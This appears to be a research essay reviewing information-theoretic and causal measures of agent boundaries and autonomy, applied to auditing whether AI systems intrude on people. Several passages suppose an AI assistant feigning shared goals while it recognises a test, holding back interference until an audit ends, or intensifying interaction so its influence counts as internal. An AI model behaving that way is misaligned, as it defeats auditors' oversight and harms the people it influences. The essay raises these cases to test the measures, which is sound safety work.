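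In the Lorenz attractor, a single point moves chaotically, circling one region of space for a while and then switching to another. The algorithm labelled the point as inside when it was near the left region, outside when it was near the right, and boundary when it was in between. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as one object that changes phase. That makes sense as physics, but an auditor couldn't treat this "inside" as an agent's inside, because all three labels describe the same point at different times.

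In the last test, simulated particles formed something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grew rotating flagella. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and hoped the algorithm would separate the cell's parts. It found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The algorithm therefore treated the membrane as a new object when it grew flagella, and it kept relabeling eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane. An auditor who wanted to protect the cell throughout its life would have to decide which of these objects were part of it.

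Beck and Ramstead also warn against relying on this version for prediction. It assumes linear dynamics, and without new data its labels gradually become equally likely. It therefore can't be used for davidad's test of whether an action pierces a boundary, which compares the predictions of two models.

One could also build the boundary's purpose into the algorithm. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adapts the algorithm to product design by penalising boundaries that fail to meet the designer's requirements. When the data are weak, the requirements largely determine the type of boundary, and when the data are completely uninformative, the requirements alone determine it. This is useful in product design, but in a safety test it would let whoever wrote the requirements influence where a person's boundary is drawn.

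### Clustering by shared information

Gunnar Zarncke's Unsupervised Agent Discovery, published in December 2025, looks specifically for agents. He worries that our intuitions will miss powerful agents that don't have a single body, and he thinks overlooking an agent is more dangerous than seeing one too many. He also accepts that all real boundaries leak, since an agent that let nothing in couldn't learn anything. His method works as follows:

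1. Filter out variables that show too little activity.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small leak of ε bits. The next inside and the next outside should be nearly independent once you know the cluster's present inside, senses and actions.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and try again.
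5. Sort each cluster's variables into senses, actions and inside, and count everything else as environment.

Other researchers use different criteria, growing a boundary for as long as doing so raises the system's autonomy, or drawing borders by integrated information.

Zarncke tested his method on simulated agents, simple controllers that shared an environment, and reported three problems. When agents share resources or otherwise interact, the algorithm quickly merges them into one. It also merges agents that behave identically, such as separate solar panels that all respond to sunlight in the same way. Unless it has a lot of data, it misclassifies variables that rarely change, so he altered his simulated agents to avoid rare changes.

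Zarncke came to think the merging made sense, because agents that affect each other are not independent in the way a strict blanket requires. But step 4 makes the problem worse, because the algorithm tries fewer and larger clusters whenever a boundary leaks too much. An AI that intrudes heavily on a person may therefore end up in the same cluster as that person, and the largest intrusions would then get the lowest scores.

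Two of these problems arise with the one-bit agent. In a recording of one self-guarded agent, the bit never changes, so step 1 removes it. The unguarded agent's bit does change, so the method is more likely to detect an agent when it is under attack. If we pool recordings of many watched agents, each agent's bit and the AI's copy share 1 bit of mutual information, so the clustering step may group the agent with the AI watching it.

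Zarncke lists further obstacles. An unrecorded common cause can make separate agents look like one, and agents may change during the recording, perhaps in response to it. The method also requires observing an agent's internal variables, which is possible for some AI systems but not for people. He says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. He is optimistic mainly because humans learned to do it.

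### Finding agents by experiment

Zarncke suggests that intervening would reveal more than watching, and compares it to prodding something to see whether it moves away. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already used this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

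Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but one time in four it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenters switch to usually putting the cheese on the left, and let the mouse learn this over many trials, the two probabilities swap and the mouse starts choosing left. It would also change its choice if the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way.

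To find agents in a larger system, the algorithm represents each rule as a separate variable, called a mechanism variable. Examples are the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's policy. Experimenters then change one variable at a time, holding the others fixed, and record what responds.

The next experiments distinguish goals from means. When the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so it counts as a goal. Finally, the experimenters cut the mouse's choice off from all its effects. The mouse stops responding to where the cheese is, which confirms that it was adapting for the sake of the consequences. The algorithm assigns decisions and goals connected in this way to the same agent.

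This test is probably most useful for boundary research because it can separate influence an AI aims for from influence it merely has. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If its developers built the model from past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to content would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the system's policy. By this test, the system would be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although an earlier analysis had found that such a system has no incentive to manipulate them. Infiltration can't show this, because it doesn't depend on what an influence is for.

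But the definition has some odd consequences. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have designed it differently for such a heater. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training an AI with rewards as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which can no longer change. The one-bit agent, which has no choices to make in most of our versions, wouldn't usually count either. Even when the algorithm succeeds, it finds an agent's decisions and goals but doesn't identify which other variables are inside the agent.

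The result also depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that a modeller can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the modeller leaves out a goal, the algorithm labels that goal's direct causes as goals instead. A commenter on a summary of *Discovering Agents* objects that people can change their policy in response to a single event, which makes it hard to separate policies from ordinary events.

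Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer, but only if agents always choose optimally and experimenters can change every mechanism in ways the agents know about. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) narrows the original abstract's claim by adding that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Tom Everitt, a co-author, commented under zac_kenton's announcement of the work that its main value was conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms exist was "almost irrelevant". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly adopts the definition without the algorithm.

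An auditor needs a practical procedure, and this one would be difficult to use on people. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person that her actions now have different consequences. But the experimenters must also make those consequences real. To test whether a patient's refusal of treatment is a decision in the required sense, they would have to arrange for her refusals to have no effect, which is itself a serious violation.

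### A person who works through an AI assistant

Suppose someone works all day through an AI assistant. She reads its summaries, approves the emails it drafts, and has little direct contact with anyone else. To test whether the assistant respects her boundary, an auditor must first decide whether the assistant is inside or outside that boundary.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm might label the assistant as her boundary, since nearly everything between her and her colleagues passes through it, as momentum passes through the stationary balls in Newton's cradle. It might also treat her and the assistant as one object, if that gave a simpler description of the office. The labels could change when she closes her laptop. If the assistant is part of her boundary, a misleading summary counts as something she perceives and doesn't increase infiltration.

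Zarncke's method would probably merge her and the assistant into one agent, because they interact constantly. If the assistant then rewrote her plans, the change would be inside that agent, so a leakage score would not register it. Colleagues who used the assistant in much the same way might be merged into the same agent too.

For Kenton and colleagues, the answer depends on goals. In an assistance game, a robot shares a user's goal but has to work out what she wants from her behaviour. Their algorithm assigns all the decisions in this game to a single agent, which they regard as a mistake and hope to fix. An assistant trained to keep her subscribed would have a different goal, so the algorithm could identify it as a second agent. The mistake is fairly convenient for an auditor, because the assistants the algorithm misses are the ones that share the user's goals. But an assistant that recognised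 the experiment could act as if it shared her goals until the experiment ended.

The safest option for an auditor is probably to set the boundary by hand, around the person's body, before that person starts using the assistant. The assistant then stays outside the boundary however closely the two work together. A person who came to rely on the assistant for memory and planning might reasonably object, much as someone might object to an auditor who treated their hearing aid as part of the environment.

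## Individuality: how far a system's past predicts its future

A theory from biology tries both to find a boundary and to score it, whereas most methods for finding boundaries leave the scoring open. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to pick out individual organisms without knowing what life there was like, so it couldn't rely on membranes, genes or reproduction. They proposed that an individual is something that carries information about itself from the past into the future. On this view, individuality comes in degrees, and one individual can live inside another, as cells do in bodies. The journal version, published under the same title (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), kept the mathematics and renamed the measures.

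### Two ways of dividing the credit

Call the system's present state S, its next state S′ and the environment's present state E. Together, S and E provide I(S′;S,E) bits about the next state. We can count the system's contribution first and then ask what the environment adds:

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

Or we can count the environment's contribution first:

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

The theory names three of these terms:

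- A* = I(S′;S) is how well the system's present state predicts its next state on its own.
- nC = I(S′;E|S), or non-closure, is what the environment adds once we know the system's state.
- A = I(S′;S|E) is what the system's state adds once we know the environment's.

Both lines give the same total, so

A* + nC = A + I(S′;E)

When the system and the environment would each predict the same thing, A* counts the prediction toward the system and A counts it toward the environment. In the 2020 version, A* is called organismal individuality, A is called colonial individuality, and nC is called environmental determination. Three of the five authors had helped to tentatively propose A in *Autonomy* (2008).

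If nC is zero, the system is informationally closed. This can happen trivially, because nothing in the environment has any bearing on the system, as with a clock in a sealed box. Closure is non-trivial when the environment does predict the system's next state but the system already contains that information. For example, some flowers open around dawn because of an internal clock. The sun's position predicts the opening, but so does the clock, so the sun adds nothing. Rearranging the equation above gives a measure of this:

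A* − A = I(S′;E) − nC

The value is high when the environment predicts the system's next state well but adds little to what the system's own state reveals.

The 2020 version also divides the total into four parts: information found only in the system, information found only in the environment, shared information found in both, and complementary information, which is available only from the two together. A* is the system-only part plus the shared part, and A is the system-only part plus the complementary part, so A* − A is shared information minus complementary information. Theorists disagree about how to calculate the four parts in general, but for the one-bit agent the three main scores determine them if none of the parts is negative.

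### Scores for the one-bit agent

As before, any attack or message is already in the environment when the step begins. The watching AI has already made its copy.

| Version | A* | nC | A | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1 | −0.469 |
| Self-guarded | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Watched | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Persuaded | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unguarded agent's nC equals its infiltration, 0.469 bits, which leaves 0.531 of the 1 bit for A*. A is 1 because someone who knows about the attack still needs the bit to predict anything.

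These measures count the senses as part of the environment, so they register persuasion, which is their main advantage over infiltration. For the same reason, they also register ordinary perception.

The measures don't distinguish the restored agent from the watched one, whose AI never writes. In both cases A is 0, because the AI's copy predicts the next bit as well as the agent's current bit does. *Autonomy* recommends A for cases where the system cannot influence its environment, but here the agent's bit has already influenced the environment, because the AI copied it. Copying the bit lowers the watched agent's A from 1 to 0 without changing the agent.

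Both agents also get the highest possible value of A* − A. Krakauer and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that a system has information about its environment. But mutual information is symmetric, so the value can also be high because the environment has information about the system, as in these two cases.

The only worked example in the 2020 paper, a pair of yes-or-no units that influence each other, produces a similar pattern. When the system strongly follows an environment that changes slowly, A* is high and A and nC are low. Krakauer and colleagues see this as adaptation, but a thermometer, which most people wouldn't call autonomous, would score the same way in a slowly warming room.

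Treating the attack and the repair as separate steps distinguishes the two agents. The restored agent scores (0.531, 0.469, 0) for A*, nC and A in each step, while the watched agent still scores (1, 0, 0). But an auditor would have to record faster than the AI makes its repairs. *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality* (Bourrat) attributes such problems to the measures being associative rather than causal. An interventional version, which changes the AI's copy to see whether the bit follows, distinguishes the two agents however fast the auditor records.

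A also does not detect attacks, since the unguarded agent scores as well as the self-guarded one. The scores match because A includes complementary information, which here comes from combining the bit with the attack. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the information only the system has may be a better measure of autonomy. By that measure, the unguarded agent scores 0.531 and the self-guarded agent scores 1, which is the right order, but the watched agent still scores 0.

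### Growing a boundary

Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding an individual by starting with a small system and adding pieces of its environment. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the new piece probably belongs to the individual. If autonomy doesn't rise, the piece was unnecessary. They expect that adding an animal's metabolism to a model of its movements will improve the model's predictions, but adding a second animal's limbs probably won't.

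However, they also prove that neither autonomy measure can fall as the system grows. If ΔS is the added piece, then

new A* = old A* + I(ΔS′;S|S′) + I(S′,ΔS′;ΔS|S)

Neither of the added terms can be negative, nor can the corresponding terms for A. Adding parts to a system therefore never lowers its score, and no system scores higher than the whole world. The second animal's limbs do raise the score, because their past predicts their own future. Similarly, two self-guarded agents that never interact have an A* of 1 each and 2 together.

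Krakauer and colleagues conclude that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty on size, but they don't propose a specific one. A fixed penalty per variable wouldn't separate the two self-guarded agents. Each variable adds 1 bit of autonomy, so a penalty below 1 bit merges the agents, and a penalty above 1 bit rejects both. The penalty per variable would have to rise as the system grows, and the analyst who set it would largely be deciding how big an individual can be. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) faces the same problem in a related theory and notes that without a constraint everything would trivially be one individual. His solution includes a penalty on the length of the computer program needed to locate a region.

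Non-closure can rise or fall as the system grows, so requiring it to fall makes the test stricter. The stricter test correctly excludes the second self-guarded agent, because adding it doesn't change nC. But it wrongly counts attackers as part of the agents they attack. Adding the source of the attacks to the unguarded agent raises A* from 0.531 to 1 and lowers nC from 0.469 to 0. Adding the persuading AI to the persuaded agent raises A* from 0 to 1 and lowers nC from 1 to 0. Zarncke's clustering method had a similar weakness. This is a serious problem for a test of boundary respect, because the AIs with the most influence over a person are the ones the test is most likely to count as part of that person.

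### A rock, an ant colony, a virus and a change of mind

A rock can have a high A* because it is very stable, provided the rocks in the sample differ from one another. If they were all in the same state, there would be nothing to predict and A* would be 0. Suppose instead that we record the scratches on a thousand different rocks. Each rock's pattern this year predicts its pattern next year almost perfectly, and the surroundings add almost nothing. If the pattern takes 100 bits to describe, the rock has an A* and an A of nearly 100, compared with 1 for the self-guarded agent.

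An experiment on artificial agents suggests this problem is general. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) evolved small neural networks to follow a path and compared many proposed measures of autonomy on the 97 networks that completed every training path. These networks were deterministic, and A* had a 0.99 correlation with the entropy of their states. For systems without noise, then, A* mostly measures how varied their states are, which has little to do with whether they maintain themselves.

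Krakauer and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They write that an individual also needs some way of correcting errors, and that this self-preservation helps to distinguish living things from physical ones. That seems right, but none of their formulas includes it. Detecting it would require disturbing the system to see whether it recovers or defends itself, as the self-guarded agent does when attacked and the rock does not when scratched. Doubrovinski reaches a similar conclusion about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow one simple rule. He argues that his own autonomy criterion would favour some regions over others only if the grid had membranes that repair themselves. He lists finding a rule that produces such membranes, and proving that it works, as an open problem.

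Krakauer and colleagues use the ant colony and the virus to motivate their theory, but they don't calculate scores for either. Most worker ants never reproduce, yet the colony persists and adapts. Suppose an ant switches between foraging and nursing whenever its nestmates signal, and that the signals come at random half the time. Its scores are A* = 0, nC = 1 and A = 1, so it is a perfect colonial individual. But a one-bit agent whose attacker flips its bit half the time gets the same scores. In the 2014 version of the theory, Krakauer and colleagues expected a colony to have a high A* − A because it depends on complex synergies, but complementary information lowers that value. The 2020 version uses A instead, which fits the formulas better.

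A virus contains a genome but needs a host cell's machinery to copy itself. Across generations, the parent's genome is the best predictor of the offspring's, so A* is probably high. What happens from minute to minute inside a cell depends on both the genome and the host, so nC probably rises. Whether the virus looks like an individual therefore depends partly on the length of the time step.

People who change their minds are the most important case for AI safety. Suppose someone holds a yes-or-no opinion, and on one day in four she reads a decisive argument, equally likely to favour either side, and adopts its conclusion. Her scores are A* = 0.456, nC = 0.544 and A = 0.75. The unguarded agent, which is under attack, does better on all three. Her scores are also the same whether the arguments are sound or manipulative. If she instead changes her mind through private reflection, A* can stay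 high if S includes her thoughts. If S includes only her opinion, the change looks like noise and lowers A*, even though nobody has influenced her.

Pursuing a goal well can lower the scores too. Ingel and colleagues trained an agent to collect food that appeared in the corners of a grid, and defined its internal state as the corners it was heading for. Both autonomy measures fell as its behaviour approached the optimum. When the food was always worth pursuing, the information only the agent had ended at zero, because the food's location determined where the agent went.

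One response is to look for something more stable than opinions or destinations. The 2014 version mentions a "personality-type" as a possible unit of description, and someone's way of weighing arguments may stay the same for years while her opinions change. But if her way of weighing arguments never changes, a recording of her alone gives an A* of 0, because there is no variation to predict. Even her personality may change over a lifetime. Doubrovinski doubts that the theory can follow an individual whose characteristics are gradually replaced, because it compares a fixed set of variables from one step to the next. He calls this reading provisional. In his own theory, everything about an individual can eventually change, as long as only a little changes at each step and disturbances to earlier stages affect later ones.

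### Variables, timescales and data

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how to choose the best variables, and that the timescale is critical because the patterns they are looking for may disappear over very short or very long steps. The unguarded agent's A*, for example, is 0.531 over one step but only about 0.008 over ten. Krakauer and colleagues believe few variables or timescales can be chosen in advance, and they expect to learn which ones work by searching for individuals. This is reasonable for exploring an unfamiliar ecosystem, but an auditor who tries many variables and timescales will have many chances to find a flattering score.

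The scores also depend on the agent's surroundings. In Albantakis's experiment, A was close to zero when the signs for left and right kept the same meaning, and about 1 bit when their meanings changed between trials, so that remembering them helped. She points out that information measures based on observed behaviour are "not intrinsic properties of the agent itself". A person's score could therefore fall because they moved to an easier job, without anyone intruding on them.

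Burgess (2020) notes in *Information and Causality in Promise Theory* that mutual information, as Krakauer and colleagues use it, also requires an observer with access to the internal states on both sides. Zarncke's method similarly requires someone who can see the relevant states.

Even with full access, the auditor needs a lot of data. A single recording of the self-guarded agent gives an A* of 0, because its bit never changes. To get the score of 1, the auditor must pool recordings of many such agents or restart one many times. Pooling recordings of people means assuming that they all work roughly the same way.

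The amount of data required also grows very quickly with the number of variables. The simplest estimates count how often each combination of states occurs, and they usually come out too high when there are too few samples. For a system with k states, an environment with m states and N independent samples, a standard approximation puts the excess at up to about (k − 1)²/(2N ln 2) bits for A* and k(k − 1)(m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for nC. A few hundred samples are enough for the one-bit agent with a one-bit environment. But if the system and the environment each have ten yes-or-no variables, keeping the excess below 0.1 bits may take about 7.5 million samples for A* (about nine days at ten samples a second) and 7.7 billion for nC (about 24 years). Successive moments in a real recording are not independent, so the number needed is probably higher. If the auditor collects too few samples, an AI that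 isn't influencing the person may appear to be.

Researchers manage with less data by simplifying heavily. In a second experiment, Ingel and colleagues sorted an agent's memory into 15 levels and gave its environment six states. That allows 1,350 combinations of present memory, next memory and environment, though many probably never occur. They had 600 samples for each estimate.

Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026), in *Community First Theory*, tested A* − A on living cells. They tracked 105 *Tetrahymena*, which are swimming single-celled organisms, at ten frames a second. They represented each cell only by its kinetic energy, and its environment by the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber. They interpret the measure differently from Krakauer and colleagues. If a cell's movement is correlated with its neighbours' but A* − A is indistinguishable from zero, they call the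 cell "information-closed" and treat this as a sign of autonomy.

In the middle of a cell's life, its own kinetic energy provided an average of 0.940 bits about its next value, while its neighbours' provided 0.050 bits. The average A* − A was about 0.03 bits. Ikegami and colleagues shuffled the neighbours' data to estimate what chance alone could produce, which gave thresholds between 0.022 and 0.048 bits for different cells. The cells' influence on themselves was easy to measure, but the effect involving their neighbours was about the same size as the noise. An auditor looking for subtle influence by an AI would be trying to measure an effect like the neighbours', in a person with far more than one variable.

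## Causal autonomy: how far a system determines its own next state

The restored and watched agents produce the same recordings, in which the bit and the AI's copy agree at the start of every step. No calculation on these recordings can show whether the next bit comes from the agent or from the AI, and longer recordings would not help.

An experimenter can find out by making the bit and the copy disagree. Suppose we set the agent's bit with one fair coin toss and the AI's copy with another, then let one step run:

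| Agent's bit | AI's copy | Next bit if restored | Next bit if watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agents differ only in the two middle rows, which never occur in the recordings. The restored agent's next bit always matches the copy, so the AI supplies the whole bit. The watched agent's next bit always matches its own earlier bit. Kenton and colleagues find causal arrows in a similar way.

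### Effective information

Effective information is the mutual information between a cause and its effect when an experimenter sets the cause at random, with every state equally likely. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues introduced it. For a cause with N states, where state i leads to effect j with probability pᵢⱼ, the formula is

EI = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(N pᵢⱼ / Σₖ pₖⱼ)

The formula uses the probability of moving from one state to another, but not how often each state occurs. The score is high when each cause has a definite effect and different causes have different effects.

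Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, rebuilt the individuality measures on this basis. They object that measures such as A* depend on which states an observer happens to record, although how a system responds to its surroundings should not. They therefore set the states of the system and its environment independently at random, and divide the effective information into the part the system provides alone, the part the environment provides alone, and a synergistic part, called flexibility, that only the two together provide.

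The disputed shared-information term in the individuality measures disappears here, because two independently set causes have nothing in common. Yang and colleagues prove this from five axioms, but one could question the axioms. Suppose a door opens only if two people both turn their keys. If you know that either person refused, you know the door will stay shut, which looks like shared information even if the two people act independently. The method instead assigns 0.311 bits to each person separately and 0.189 bits to the two in combination.

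For the one-bit agent, the three parts are:

| Version | Agent alone | Environment alone | Only both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-guarded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restored | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Watched | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuaded | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The restored and watched agents get different scores. But the persuaded agent gets the same score as the restored one, so the method doesn't distinguish a message from a break-in. It also misses the watched agent's loss of privacy. To detect that, an auditor would have to reverse the experiment by setting the agent's bit and checking whether the AI's copy changes.

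The method extends to several influences at once. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines the synergy of a group of causes as the effective information of the whole group minus the sum of what its parts provide separately, and proves that this is never negative for discrete variables. Suppose two AIs each send a random bit, and the agent's next state is a single bit that records whether the two match. An auditor who tested one AI at a time would measure 0 bits of influence from each, even though together they determine the agent's next state completely.

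### Rare attacks and self-repair

Setting every variable at random hides how much the unguarded agent normally determines its own next state. Its current bit normally provides 0.531 bits of information about the next one. When the experimenter sets the attack variable by coin toss, attacks come half the time, and the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the current bit was. The agent's own contribution therefore falls to 0, however rare attacks normally are.

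The same agent has a flexibility of 1 bit, the maximum for a single bit. Yang and colleagues want flexibility to measure how well a system copes with a changing environment. Their example is a snowflake, which melts when the air warms, whereas a living thing might move somewhere cooler. But the formula doesn't distinguish an agent that responds to its environment from one that its environment controls.

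Their evidence from biology is consistent with both readings. They examined 63 published models of gene networks and found that, among groups of three genes, feedback loops had the highest average flexibility. When they repeatedly changed the surroundings of two three-gene groups, the group with a flexibility of 0.566 settled into a wider variety of steady states than the group with a flexibility of 0. That variety might help a cell adapt, or it might mean that outside conditions control these genes more closely.

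An earlier version of the idea avoids the problem with rare attacks. *Autonomy*, the 2008 paper by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues, includes a "causal" measure for cases where the system and environment influence each other and the analyst knows how they interact. Albantakis explains that the causal version of A* sets the system's states at random but with their usual frequencies. If we do this for the one-bit agent and keep attacks at their usual rate, the unguarded agent's own contribution returns to 0.531 bits and the synergistic part is 0.469 bits. The other four rows of the table stay the same, so the results for the restored and watched agents still differ.

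Usual frequencies reflect how much an AI interferes now, so they can understate how much it could interfere. Suppose an AI can replace the agent's bit with a random one but does so only once in a thousand steps. At that rate the agent's own contribution is 0.994 bits, which looks like nearly complete independence. Equal frequencies give more weight to what the AI could do: if the experimenter turns the override on half the time, the contribution falls to 0.189 bits. An auditor probably needs both figures, since an AI could hold back until the audit was over.

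Neither choice settles who is responsible for a joint effect. *Autonomy* accepts that when the system and environment act synergistically, the analyst can't credit the result to either alone, and it treats this as a question about the attribution of control. Most people would blame the attacker for the 0.469 bits in the unguarded agent's case, but they would be relying on a view about who ought to control the bit.

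*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) uses smaller interventions. The test starts from a state the system is actually in, uses a coin toss to decide whether to flip one variable, and measures what changes. If nothing else is random, the score is 1 bit when the flip changes the outcome and 0 when it doesn't. Flipping the watched agent's bit changes its next bit, but flipping the restored agent's bit does not. The unguarded agent's own score is 1 bit if any attack is held fixed during the test, and 0.531 bits if the attack is unpredictable noise that arrives later.

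LuValle and colleagues also have a test for memory that passes through the environment. Suppose an AI reads the agent's bit in one step and writes it back in the next. If we flip the bit, the change reappears two steps later, so the agent seems to have remembered it. They would run the experiment again while holding the environment to the course it would have taken without the flip. The change then doesn't reappear, because the AI was storing it. The test could help when people keep their plans in an AI assistant, although the experimenter still has to decide beforehand that the assistant belongs to the environment.

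Self-repair causes more trouble for all of these scores. Suppose an agent stores its bit in three places and, at each step, resets all three to the majority value. Its eight possible states lead to only two next states, so its effective information is 1 bit. Three unconnected bits that keep their values have 3 bits of effective information, so the self-repairing agent scores lower than the inert one. An agent that always returned to a single preferred state, as a body returns to its normal temperature, would score 0. LuValle and colleagues warn against treating a system's erasure of a disturbance as evidence that it lacks agency.

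LuValle and colleagues also construct pairs of controllers with identical information scores and opposite results. For example, two people might respond to the weather equally reliably, one by taking an umbrella only when it rains and the other only when it's dry. The researchers conclude that a system needs causal information to regulate itself against unpredictable challenges, but that having this information doesn't show it regulates itself well.

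### Granger autonomy

The neuroscientist Anil Seth's measure requires no interventions. In *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, Seth (2007) treats a system as autonomous to the extent that its own past improves predictions of its future beyond those based on its environment's past. He adapted this from Granger causality, a test from economics in which one series of measurements "causes" another if it helps to predict it. The analyst usually fits one regression using only the environment's past and another that adds the system's own past, then takes the logarithm of the ratio of their error variances. If adding the system's past cuts the variance from 4 to 1, the score is log₂ 4 = 2.

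This measure and A are similar. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, by Barnett, Barrett and Seth, connects Granger's test with information theory for variables that follow a bell curve. By the same algebra, Granger autonomy for such variables is twice A when both use the same history, so a Granger autonomy of 2 corresponds to an A of 1 bit.

Like A, Granger autonomy doesn't distinguish the restored agent from the watched one. Ordinary linear regression also misses some joint effects. If an attacker flips the unguarded agent's bit half the time, A is still 1 bit, but a linear regression shows no relationship, so Granger autonomy is 0.

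In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth tested the measure on simulated predators and found that evolutionary adaptation raised their autonomy. Ingel and colleagues, however, found that training their food-collecting agent lowered its scores. The studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but an auditor can't assume that a more capable agent will score higher. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later argued for reformulating the measure for systems with several variables.

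Granger autonomy is useful mainly because an auditor can calculate it from ordinary recordings of continuous quantities, such as heart rate. It is probably best as an easy first check, since a hidden common cause can distort the result.

### Integrated information as a border

The measures so far assume that somebody has already separated the agent from its environment. Integrated information uses interventions to look for the border as well. It comes from integrated information theory, Tononi's disputed theory of consciousness, but the mathematics can serve as a test of unity without that claim. Roughly, it works as follows:

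1. Choose a set of elements, and establish by experiment how each responds to the others.
2. Cut the set in two by replacing the signals between the halves with random noise.
3. Measure how much the cut changes what the set's present state implies about its past and future.
4. Try every possible cut and keep the smallest change, which is the set's integrated information, Φ.
5. Repeat for other sets, and draw borders around those where Φ is higher than in similar sets.

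Φ solves a problem with the individuality measures, which scored two self-guarded agents that never interact higher as a pair than individually. Cutting between them changes nothing, so the pair has a Φ of 0. But the one-bit agent also has a Φ of 0 in every version, because it has no parts to separate.

Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, tried the method on a model of how fission yeast, a single-celled fungus, divides. The model has nine proteins, each present or absent, which activate or inhibit one another. One sends signals but receives none, so it can't belong to an integrated set. When division was complete, the other eight formed the most integrated set, with a Φ of 0.431, compared with 0.090 for a group of three. This set kept its border in all eight states of the division cycle for which Φ is defined.

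Marshall and colleagues then examined a stripped-down network with just enough connections to reproduce the same cycle. The network as a whole had a Φ of 0. Its largest integrated part had six proteins and formed a border in only three of the eight states. Both networks go through the same sequence of states during normal division, so someone watching it could not tell which one has a stable border.

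The yeast model also shows that outside control can differ from self-control. Earlier researchers had found four proteins that an experimenter can hold fixed to steer the network to the end of division from any starting state. Of the network's 49 mechanisms, 42 influence the future of at least one of these four, compared with 30 for the other proteins. The four don't act as a unit within the network. An outside controller would therefore take over variables that the cell itself regulates heavily. An auditor might want to monitor variables like these for intrusion, though this is only one small model.

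Even in the full network, the border can change, shrinking to six proteins in one state outside the normal cycle. The model also leaves out the cell membrane. Marshall and colleagues say a fuller model might place the membrane outside the cell's causal border, as a helpful background condition. That would be awkward for boundary research, because the cell membrane is its standard example of a boundary.

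Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, found a more serious problem for tests of AI. They modelled an agent and its environment as two infinitely large groups of on-off units. The agent's units influence each other with strength r, the two groups influence each other with strength c, and the environment's units don't influence each other. Near the critical point, where a small change in the connections has a very large effect, the agent's integrated information is proportional to r, while that of the agent and environment together is proportional to c², with the same constant.

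In this model, the critical point occurs where r + c² = 2. When c is 0.8, r is 1.36 and c² is 0.64, so the agent alone is more integrated than the agent and environment together. When c is 1.2, r is 0.56 and c² is 1.44, so the agent and environment together are more integrated. The border therefore expands to include the environment when c rises past 1. In a second model, where the agent has separate sensing and acting parts, strong internal feedback can keep the border around the agent even when coupling is strong.

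If this holds more generally, an AI could move a person's boundary by interacting with them more intensely, and its influence would then count as internal. Zarncke's clustering method and the individuality measures can fail in the same way. But the evidence comes from idealised models, and Aguilera and Di Paolo changed the standard method, for example by considering effects but not causes.

The choice of formula also affects the result. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared six versions of integrated information on simulated networks of eight nodes, and no two agreed consistently across all the analyses. An auditor who used integrated information to draw a boundary would therefore have to justify the version as well as the data.

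### Disagreements between measures

Albantakis's comparison of evolved networks shows that an auditor's results depend heavily on which kind of autonomy they measure. Among networks that had evolved different wiring for the same task, the observed version of A hardly varied, but the causal version varied a lot. The two versions correlated at 0.70, and A* correlated with effective information at 0.78.

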